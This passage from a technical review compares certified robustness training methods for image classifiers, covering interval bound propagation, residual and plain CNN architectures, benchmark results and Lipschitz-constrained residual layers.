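The width regulariser could have a much stronger effect in a deep residual network. If it applied to the sums after eight identical blocks and kept their widths within twice the input width, each block could multiply the width by at most $2^{1/8}$, or about 1.09, so each branch could add only about 9%. This might stabilise training or leave the branches contributing too little.

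Shi and colleagues expect their initialisation to help more in deep networks, where the initial bounds are wider. Their direct evidence is a training curve for ResNeXt on Tiny ImageNet, in which the new initialisation lowers certified error, mainly in the early epochs.

The largest improvement in the 160-epoch ablation came from BN after a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Many residual networks have no such layer, because they average each channel over the whole image before a small final classifier, so the improvement may not carry over to them. Results from the residual networks that Shi and colleagues trained may not carry over either, because those networks have a hidden fully connected layer.

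## Comparisons of depth, width and residual design

Shi and colleagues trained a plain network, CNN-7, and two residual networks, WideResNet and ResNeXt, on interval bounds with their complete method, including BN throughout, so their results show whether the residual networks certify more images than the plain one. The table gives certified errors with standard deviations over five runs for CNN-7 and three for the residual networks, except on Tiny ImageNet, where no standard deviations are reported.

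| Dataset and radius | Epochs | CNN-7 | WideResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 70 | 11.03 ± 0.13% | 11.76 ± 0.07% | 13.43 ± 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70 | 68.81 ± 0.24% | 68.71 ± 0.29% | 70.62 ± 0.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 | 65.58 ± 0.32% | 65.91 ± 0.14% | 66.91 ± 0.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 82.36% | 82.75% | 85.78% |

On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 and WideResNet have nearly the same certified error. Which is lower depends on the length of training, and the gap of 0.33 points after 160 epochs is about as large as the spread between runs of CNN-7. ResNeXt's certified error is higher by more than chance would explain. Clean errors after 160 epochs follow the same order (51.72% for CNN-7, 51.95% for WideResNet and 53.68% for ResNeXt), so the residual networks have no advantage in clean accuracy either. They also took about twice as long to train as CNN-7.

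The Tiny ImageNet result is more surprising, because WideResNet had beaten CNN-7 by 3.2 points in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. That lead disappeared in the study by Shi and colleagues, but their WideResNet was only a fifth of the size. CNN-7's error also fell by almost five points, from 87.31% to 82.36%, in a tenth of the epochs. Shi and colleagues had changed its BN, initialisation and warmup, and they cropped the images differently. The earlier lead may therefore have come from WideResNet's size, from poor training of CNN-7, or from both. A full-sized WideResNet trained with the new method would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

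All these residual networks are shallow. WideResNet has three blocks, and ResNeXt has three on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet. Even if every block doubled the interval widths, three blocks would widen them only eightfold. For Tiny ImageNet, Shi and colleagues also reduced ResNeXt's bottleneck width from 32 to 8, so that network is both deeper and narrower than the CIFAR-10 version. ResNeXt trailed CNN-7 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.4 points on Tiny ImageNet.

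The comparison does not cover pooling either. Shi and colleagues removed the average pooling layer from WideResNet because it harmed every training method they tried, but they report no figures. Pooling may do harm because averaging preserves the mean interval width but shrinks the differences between images. If 64 pooled values varied independently from image to image, their average would vary an eighth as much, so the interval width would be eight times as large relative to those differences.

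### What tightness predicts for width and depth

The architectures above differ in too many ways to show why one does better than another. In their 2023 analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues vary width and depth separately. They explain the results with propagation tightness, the ratio of the width of the tightest possible box to the width of the box IBP computes layer by layer.

In a network of two linear layers, an input influences an output along one path through each hidden neuron, and IBP does not account for cancellation between paths of opposite sign. The IBP box therefore equals the tightest box for every input region only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths have the same sign. If no weight is zero, this condition rules out a network that computes both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. More generally, under the same assumption, the signs in one row and one column of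 the combined $d \times d$ matrix determine all the others. For $d = 10$, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

With random weights, the signs are mixed and tightness is low. The IBP radius grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons $n$, but the true radius grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, because most contributions cancel. Their ratio is approximately

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

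so a network four times as wide starts out half as tight. Depth does far more damage. In a linear network with $L$ layers and at least $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most $\tau^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. For six layers of 500 neurons, this is less than 0.0002. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, tightness is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as high as in the linear one, since half the neurons are off.

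At initialisation, both extra width and extra depth loosen the bounds. The argument for width concerns what a trained network can represent. Suppose a linear network compresses $d$ input values to $k$ and then reconstructs them. If the data vary in only $k$ directions, it can reconstruct every image exactly, but the boxes around the images can still grow considerably. For a randomly oriented $k$-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP enlarges the radius by a factor of about $0.64k$, and that even the tightest possible box is larger by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 100$, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can copy each value and leave the box unchanged.

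### What happened when ReLU networks were made wider or deeper

To test the effect of depth, Mao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, to see how well each network fitted its training objective. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Extra capacity should have made the training data easier to fit, so overfitting can't explain the drop.

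Tightness decreased quickly up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularisation, since keeping the intervals usable reduced the flexibility of deeper networks more. That is plausible, but the paper describes only one CIFAR-10 schedule, and the deepest networks may also have needed a longer warmup.

Widening CNN-7 from half to 16 times the standard width had the opposite effect. The share of certified training images kept rising, though by less and less, while tightness fell gradually. The gains on test images were small. The next table gives certified accuracy for IBP and two methods that use it less strictly. SABR propagates a smaller box around an attacked image, and IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training.

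| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard width | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% (4×) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% (4×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% (2×) |
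| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% (2×) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% (2×) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% (2×) |

Greater width improved certified accuracy in ten of the eleven comparisons in Mao and colleagues' table, by 0.09 to 1.16 points. The exception is IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although Mao and colleagues write that width helped in all settings. Many of the gains are small enough to be noise, and the table gives no spread over runs, but their consistency is fairly convincing. Mao and colleagues add that improvements of this size match several years of progress in training methods.

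Width matters much more when the network is narrow. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons had a certified accuracy of 67.71%. Doubling the width raised this to 73.77%, and doubling it again raised it to 79.89%. Accuracy improved even though the bounds became looser, with tightness falling from 0.871 to 0.803.

Certified training does not always need very tight bounds. On a four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR had a tightness of 0.182 and a certified accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 0.803 and 51.3% for IBP, when a strong verifier checked both. At 8/255, both methods had a tightness of at least 0.95 and certified about 31%. The depth experiment used pure IBP training, so a method that needs less tightness might work with more layers at small radii.

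Width also has some theoretical support. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network reaches zero certified error on the training set with high probability, if the hidden layer is wide enough and the radius small enough. The permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/(d^{2.5}n^3)$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $n$ the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $d^{2.5}n^3$ is about $6 \times 10^{22}$, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover a radius of 2/255. Above the permitted radius, the proof gives no guarantee however wide the network is. The theorem also does not address depth or skip connections, because it applies only to two-layer networks.

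### A deeper residual network at initialisation

PreActResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer residual network that applies BN and ReLU before each convolution. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* compares it with two plain networks, CNN-7 and CNN-5. Before training, PreActResNet-18's IBP loss on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255 was more than $10^{10}$ times that of either plain network. This radius is three times the larger of the two usually used for CIFAR-10.

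A rough calculation suggests that most of the explosion comes from the layers inside the branches. Eight blocks that each doubled the interval widths would contribute a factor of only 256, so the skip connections alone can't account for a factor of $10^{10}$. To reach that, each block would have to widen the intervals about 18-fold, and its branch would still widen them about 17-fold without the skip connection.

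Pure IBP training failed on PreActResNet-18 in this study. The training setup, taken from research on fast adversarial training, ran for 30 epochs without gradually increasing the attack radius or clipping gradients. The paper attributes the failure to both of these omissions and to the network's depth, so the result is not evidence that skip connections prevent IBP training. Mirman and colleagues successfully trained deep residual networks with intervals, using a more careful schedule.

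The huge initial loss also turned out to be survivable. MTL-IBP adds a weighted IBP loss to an attack loss, whereas a related method, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the two:

$$L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

If the attack loss is 2, the IBP loss is $10^{17}$ and α is 0.1, the weighted sum is about $10^{16}$, but the product is only about 94. At radius 8/255, Exp-IBP reduced the IBP loss on PreActResNet-18 from more than $10^{17}$ to 2.67 between the first and second epochs. IBP could then certify almost 20% of the validation images, while MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was practically zero.

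The same paper tests how architecture affects resistance to actual attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, after 30 epochs of training. PGD-10 is adversarial training with ten gradient steps per image, and ForwAbs is the width penalty described earlier.

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 13.67 ± 1.30% | 12.92 ± 0.34% | 15.83 ± 1.05% |
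| CNN-7 | 14.50 ± 0.81% | 14.98 ± 0.37% | 16.03 ± 0.52% |
| CNN-5 | 15.26 ± 0.35% | 14.36 ± 0.32% | 15.28 ± 0.58% |

Exp-IBP scores 2.2 points below PGD-10 on the residual network and matches it on CNN-5. The spreads are large, but the direction is consistent with the IBP losses at initialisation. With a longer schedule of 160 epochs on CNN-7, pure IBP beat PGD-10 at this radius, by 16.7% to 15.1%, but its clean accuracy was much lower (23.5% compared with 40.0%). At 8/255, PGD-10 was far ahead of pure IBP (40.1% to 29.4%), but Exp-IBP, tuned for resistance to attacks, reached 38.4%, slightly more than adversarial training with five gradient steps (37.3%). The paper also cites earlier studies in which certified training beat multi-step adversarial training at 8/255, so the outcome there depends on the training setup and the weight given to the interval loss.

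### Does a short path help?

Mirman and colleagues suggested that skip connections help because training can begin with a short path that mostly bypasses the branches. The tightness calculation supports part of this idea. In the simplest case, every branch is a single wide linear layer with random weights and gain 1. Multiplying out $L$ blocks gives the identity, the sum of the branch matrices, and products of branch matrices that hardly affect the true width. Entries of different branches partly cancel in the sum, so the true width grows by a factor of about $1 + \sqrt{L}$, while the width computed by IBP grows by a factor of $2^L$.

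Two residual blocks have a tightness of about 0.60, compared with 0.056 for two plain layers of 500 neurons. Eight blocks have a tightness of 0.015, compared with roughly $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for eight plain layers. Skip connections thus preserve far more tightness than a plain chain of the same depth, although they also widen the intervals. Weaker branches increase tightness and narrow the intervals. With a branch gain of 1/8, eight blocks have a tightness of about 0.53.

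This helps explain why deep residual networks can be trained at all. It gives no reason to expect them to beat a shallow network, because a residual network with weak branches is close to a shallow one. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that three blocks with short paths gained nothing over CNN-7. The PreActResNet-18 results show that a short path does not protect a network at the start of training, when the branches are still at full strength.

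The experiments do not settle whether the hypothesis holds for deeper networks. Mao and colleagues found their peak at seven layers in plain chains, and the hypothesis predicts that adding skip connections to the same chains would produce a peak at a greater depth or a gentler decline. A more direct test would initialise the learned BN scale at the end of every branch to zero, so that each block initially outputs an exact copy of its input, and then record how quickly the branches grow.

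### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In most settings, linear relaxation is not a better training bound than intervals for residual networks, even though it recovers much of the cancellation across a skip connection that intervals lose. To explain this, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Jovanović and colleagues that points to the continuity and sensitivity of the bounds.

A small change to the residual block used earlier shows how a tighter bound can be discontinuous. Let

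$$y = x - \text{ReLU}(x + w), \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

where $w$ is a learned offset close to zero. The true maximum of $y$ is $-w$. CROWN's least-area rule gives the ReLU a lower line of slope 0 if $w$ is negative and slope 1 if it is positive. The upper limit on $y$ is therefore 1 for negative $w$ and $-w$ for positive $w$, so it drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero. The optimiser cannot see this coming, because the bound is flat for negative $w$ and its gradient is zero. IBP returns an upper limit of 1 on both sides, which is never tighter but has no jump.

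Sensitivity is, roughly, how strongly and irregularly a bound changes when the weights change slightly. If all other layers stay fixed, an IBP bound is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. The slope $u/(u-l)$ of a linear relaxation depends on the weights through both its numerator and its denominator, and a deep network multiplies many such slopes together. Using this slope for the lower line as well removes the jump in the example, but the upper limit becomes $1 - (1+w)^2/2$, which is curved even for a single neuron.

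Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the smoothness of the loss. They trained on bounds tightened by optimisation, which they expected to give a more favourable loss surface. Shi and colleagues quote the certified error of Lee and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 69.70%, about four points higher than that of CNN-7 with improved IBP training. Jovanović and colleagues designed relaxations to train better, but these require solving convex programs, and the reported results cover only a small MNIST network.

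Small radii are an exception. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues report a certified error of 43.61% for a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bounds to the end of training, compared with 47.15% for their improved IBP. But with loss fusion, the same version had an error of 60.44%. This increase matters particularly for residual networks, because loss fusion made linear bounds computationally practical for them.

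Two sets of results give no clear sign that linear bounds help residual networks more than plain ones. In the 160-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues, fused linear bounds during warmup raised certified error compared with plain IBP by 2.7 points on CNN-7, 2.6 on WideResNet and 3.0 on ResNeXt. In the much longer runs of Xu and colleagues, they lowered it by 2.9 points on CNN-7 but by only 2.0 to 2.3 on the three networks with skip connections.

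## Benchmarks and repeated evaluations

Benchmarks of certified training usually test many methods on a single network, CNN-7 with batch normalisation. They cannot be used to rank architectures, but they show how well a plain network performs after careful tuning, which is the baseline a residual or pooled network has to beat.

### Six methods on CNN-7

Mao and colleagues implemented six methods in one library, CTBENCH. Four of them are IBP, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, SABR, which uses a small box near an attacked image, and MTL-IBP, which mixes attack loss and IBP loss. The fifth, TAPS, propagates intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest, so that the overestimate from the intervals partly offsets the underestimate from the attack. The sixth, STAPS, is TAPS started from SABR's small box.

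All six methods use the initialisation and warmup regularisers of Shi and colleagues. Mao and colleagues tuned each method systematically and certified every network in the same way. They tried interval and linear bounds first, then ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds on each remaining image. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
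|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 48.25%, 32.59% | 28.44%, 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 30.58%, 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44%, 61.27% | 49.96%, 35.25% | 28.64%, 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05%, 64.21% | 51.49%, 35.11% | 30.63%, 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy in all three columns. Ordinary training of CNN-7 gives a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues also quote results for a recent form of randomised smoothing, whose best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

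### The effect of tuning

Careful tuning shrank the gaps between methods mainly at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from the published 0.47 points to 0.13 in the benchmark. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points. At small radii, the newer methods kept most of their advantage. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and only from 8.2 to 7.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

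Claims about architectures that rest on quoted numbers have the same weakness. The published certified accuracy for IBP training of CNN-7 on Tiny ImageNet was 17.87%. Mao and colleagues reached 19.82%, and Kaulen and colleagues later reached 21.60% with a wider search. A well-tuned residual network could therefore beat the published figure by 3.7 points without being any better than CNN-7. In the study by Xu and colleagues, WideResNet beat CNN-7 on this dataset by only 3.2 points.

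A single setting can change certified accuracy by almost two percentage points. For IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues tried four strengths of a penalty on the absolute size of the network's weights, and certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%.

### Variation between runs

The benchmark's main results come from one fixed random seed. Mao and colleagues also report averages over three seeds, and 13 of the 18 certified accuracies in the table above are higher than the corresponding average. This kind of upward bias is likely when researchers choose settings by their results on the test images with one seed.

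At 8/255, the three-seed averages of all methods except CROWN-IBP lie between 34.89% and 35.32%, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.62 points. STAPS is now first instead of MTL-IBP, but the differences are too small to rank the five methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their own best configurations with three seeds, found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

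These figures imply a minimum number of runs for comparing architectures. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, each network needs at least six runs for a true difference of 0.5 points to exceed twice its standard error. Most of the residual networks discussed so far had one to three runs.

### Dependence on the verifier

The ranking of methods can reverse when the verifier changes. The next table gives certified accuracy at 2/255 for three of the benchmark's networks under verifiers of increasing strength. The last column gives the share of images on which attacks failed, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy under any verifier.

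| Training method | Intervals | One backward pass | MN-BaB | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Xu et al. and Shi et al. certified their residual networks with interval bounds. This lowered their certified accuracy only slightly, because they also used interval bounds at the end of training. For a network trained with MTL-IBP, interval bounds would miss almost all of the robustness that a stronger verifier could prove. Comparing residual and plain networks trained with the newer methods therefore requires a branch-and-bound verifier that supports both architectures.

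The choice among verifiers of this strength seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MN-BaB and another branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images. Better verification could raise the MTL-IBP result by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.6 points at 8/255, so further progress has to come mostly from better networks and training.

The six networks also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, none of them could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 766 expected if their failures were independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically hard. But the networks share one architecture and were trained with related methods, so the cause could also be a shared limitation. CNN-5 and CNN-7 also had many failures in common on MNIST, but both are plain networks. A useful test would be whether a residual network certifies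 many of the 5,206 images, even if its average certified accuracy were no higher.

### A wider search

Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by a single result each, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead search for a Pareto front, the set of results in which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They used an automatic optimiser to train CNN-7 with 300 configurations for each of four methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) on each benchmark. The optimiser evaluated the configurations using fast verifiers, and α,β-CROWN then certified a selection from the front.

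The search produced better settings for both old and new methods. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, almost four and about three points above the benchmark, respectively. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one SABR configuration reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP improved even more, from 67.60% and 57.11% in the benchmark to 76.33% and 60.94%. Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because that generally worked better, but the tuning also changed, so removing loss fusion may not explain the whole gain.

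At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed little. IBP, the oldest, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, almost the same as the best result in CTBENCH.

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common practice, but they also measured the effect of doing so. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set made of 20% of the training images. The resulting fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may instead be due to less training data, if the networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images.

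A smaller experiment at 2/255 compared CNN-7 with wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions, all of them plain networks without residual connections. The wide version did very well, but the standard CNN-7 produced more than half of the points on SABR's front.

### Distillation

De Palma's method of learning from an adversarially trained teacher is called CC-Dist. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches the teacher's class probabilities $P$ instead of its last hidden layer:

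$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ are from the teacher's on the clean image. The IBP loss, which does not use the teacher, makes the student verifiable.

The following table compares these methods with the best earlier one, again giving clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

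| Method, all on CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, wider search | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its lead of about half a point is no larger than the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP after the wider search has certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy. CC-Dist's advantage is in clean accuracy, but the SABR configuration from the wider search matches it at 2/255.

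At 8/255, SortNet has the best certified accuracy, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, and it is not trained with bound propagation.

The AD-CERT paper also compares the two distillation methods within CTBENCH, using the same teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist certified only 59.80% at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT. De Palma's own runs averaged 64.43%, which removes most of that gap. The AD-CERT paper names the teacher as the main remaining difference and acknowledges that more tuning might help CC-Dist. Batch normalisation may also contribute to the gap, because CTBENCH takes the batch statistics from clean images and De Palma takes them from attacked ones, but neither paper tests this.

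### The residual networks in these studies

None of the four studies reports a residual or pooled network that beats CNN-7 on certified accuracy. Only De Palma trained one for certification, a PreActResNet-18 with skip connections, batch normalisation and average pooling, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It reached 74.01% clean and 53.63% certified accuracy with CC-Dist, compared with 73.40% and 52.88% without distillation.

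This is well below CNN-7's 64.43%, but the verifiers differ. OVAL does not support PreActResNet-18, so De Palma used CROWN, without branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues report CROWN results for CNN-7 with published settings of 67.35% clean and 53.21% certified accuracy for IBP, and 80.04% and 50.09% for MTL-IBP. The residual network without distillation falls between these two on both measures. It may therefore be about as good as CNN-7, though the training code and losses also differ.

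CROWN results also predict the final ranking poorly for this kind of training. Among the ten MTL-IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues fully verified at 2/255, the rank correlation between CROWN and the complete verifier was 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Running α,β-CROWN on PreActResNet-18 would be a better test.

De Palma also tried PreActResNet-18 as a teacher for CNN-7 on Tiny ImageNet. Under adversarial training, it reached 50.90% clean accuracy, compared with 47.18% for the CNN-7 teacher, and classified 39.98% of images correctly under attack, compared with 36.07%. But its student's certified accuracy was lower, at 26.09% compared with 27.40% for the CNN-7 teacher's student. The PreActResNet-18 teacher trained for only 30 epochs and the CNN-7 teacher for 100, so a longer schedule might change the result.

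On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, a plain network has overtaken WideResNet, the largest residual run, in certified accuracy. Xu and colleagues certified 8.73% of images with WideResNet at radius 1/255. De Palma's CNN-7, with a wider hidden layer before the output, averaged 14.12% with CC-Dist and 13.56% without distillation. Clean accuracy was 16.23% for WideResNet and 28.62% for CNN-7 with CC-Dist. The training loss and the verifier also changed, so these results do not show that CNN-7 is the better architecture.

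### Testing the components

Every CNN-7 in the benchmark has batch normalisation and none has skip connections or pooling, so the benchmark cannot measure the effect of any of the three. The ranking of methods might also change on a residual network. For instance, TAPS has to split the network at some point, and if that point is inside a residual block, the skip connection would bypass the split.

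Loose interval bounds across skip connections may do less harm under SABR and similar methods than under pure IBP, which most comparisons of residual and plain networks have used. These methods need less tightness at small radii, and SABR's best setting at 2/255 propagates a box with a radius of only 0.3/255. Eight residual blocks that each double the interval widths would turn this box into intervals about 0.6 wide, compared with 4 for the full input region.

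## Residual networks designed with a limited Lipschitz constant

Bound propagation computes new bounds for every image. Another deterministic approach limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, the largest factor by which it can stretch distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that the certificate then follows from the ordinary class scores, so it takes only one forward pass. Most of this work measures perturbations by their Euclidean (l2) length.

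### From margin to radius

Suppose the class scores $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the l2 norm, and let $m$ be the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. The difference between the correct score and any one wrong score is the product of $f(x)$ with a vector that contains 1, -1 and zeros. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, so a perturbation of length ε changes the difference by at most $\sqrt 2 L\varepsilon$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

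$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For a 1-Lipschitz network with margin $m$, the certified radius in the l2 norm is $m/\sqrt 2$. A margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, the radius most papers report. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* also states the theorem for other norms. In the l-infinity norm, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can move each score by $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius is $m/(2L)$.

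Dividing all scores by ten also divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. A large radius requires a large margin relative to the constant.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. In practice, researchers multiply the constants of the layers, which gives a valid upper bound that can be very loose. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, so that multiplying their constants does not loosen the bound.

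### Why the ordinary block is a problem

The usual upper bound on a residual block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of its branch. This bound compounds with depth, as interval widths do. If every branch has constant 1, the bound for twelve blocks is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and the certified radius for a given margin is 4,096 times smaller than in a 1-Lipschitz network.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that this limit is rarely tight. The block stretches a difference between two inputs by the full factor of 2 only if the branch's output changes in the same direction as its input. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and two changes of equal length then combine to a factor of $\sqrt 2$. Twelve such blocks would stretch the difference by a factor of 64 instead of 4,096.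 However, a guarantee must hold for every direction, so the block itself has to change.

### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, make the branch a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Two points that descend a convex function do not move apart, provided the steps are short enough. Let $d$ be the difference between two inputs, $g$ the difference between the gradients there, $h$ the step size and $K$ the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The Baillon–Haddad theorem, which *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) uses for the same purpose, implies $d^T g \ge \|g\|^2/K$, and therefore

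$$\|d - hg\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 2h\,d^T g + h^2\|g\|^2 \;\le\; \|d\|^2 - h\Big(\frac{2}{K} - h\Big)\|g\|^2.$$

The distance cannot grow if $h \le 2/K$. For a suitable convex function the gradient is $W^T\text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ and $K$ is $\|W\|^2$, the square of the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. The longest permitted step gives the convex potential layer:

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^T\,\text{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

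In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, whose slope is 1 or -1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two paths would give a bound of 3. The block $x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ from earlier sections is the same layer with half the step size.

The guarantee depends on the minus sign and on using the same matrix $W$ twice, which restricts what the layer can do. Where the ReLUs are differentiable, the layer's Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between -1 and 1. A single layer can therefore shrink or reflect small differences between inputs along perpendicular axes, but it cannot rotate them by 90 degrees. Adding a 90-degree rotation $A$ as an ordinary residual branch would break the guarantee, because $x + Ax$ is $\sqrt 2$ times as long as $x$. Meunier and colleagues show that existing orthogonal layers can supply the rotation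 without stretching.

### SDP-based layers

A convex potential layer scales all its neurons by the same factor. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow a separate factor for each neuron. Writing $W$ for the transpose of the matrix above, they prove that

$$x - 2\,W T^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(W^T x + b)$$

is 1-Lipschitz for any invertible diagonal matrix $T$ such that $T - W^T W$ has no negative eigenvalues. Setting every diagonal entry of $T$ to $\|W\|^2$ gives the convex potential layer.

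Suppose two neurons have weight vectors at right angles, with lengths 1 and 0.1, and no biases. The convex potential layer divides both contributions by 1, so the second neuron subtracts at most 2% of its coordinate. Setting $T = \text{diag}(1, 0.01)$ divides the contributions by 1 and 0.01 instead, and the layer computes $-|x|$ in both coordinates.

Finding the best $T$ is a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem with constraints on the eigenvalues of matrices. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced such programs to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network that is already trained. These programs give the tightest bounds of any polynomial-time method, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe difficulties with deep, wide networks. Araujo and colleagues avoid solving an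 SDP by computing $T$ from a formula based on weighted sums of the absolute entries in each row of $W^T W$, where the weights are positive and learned.

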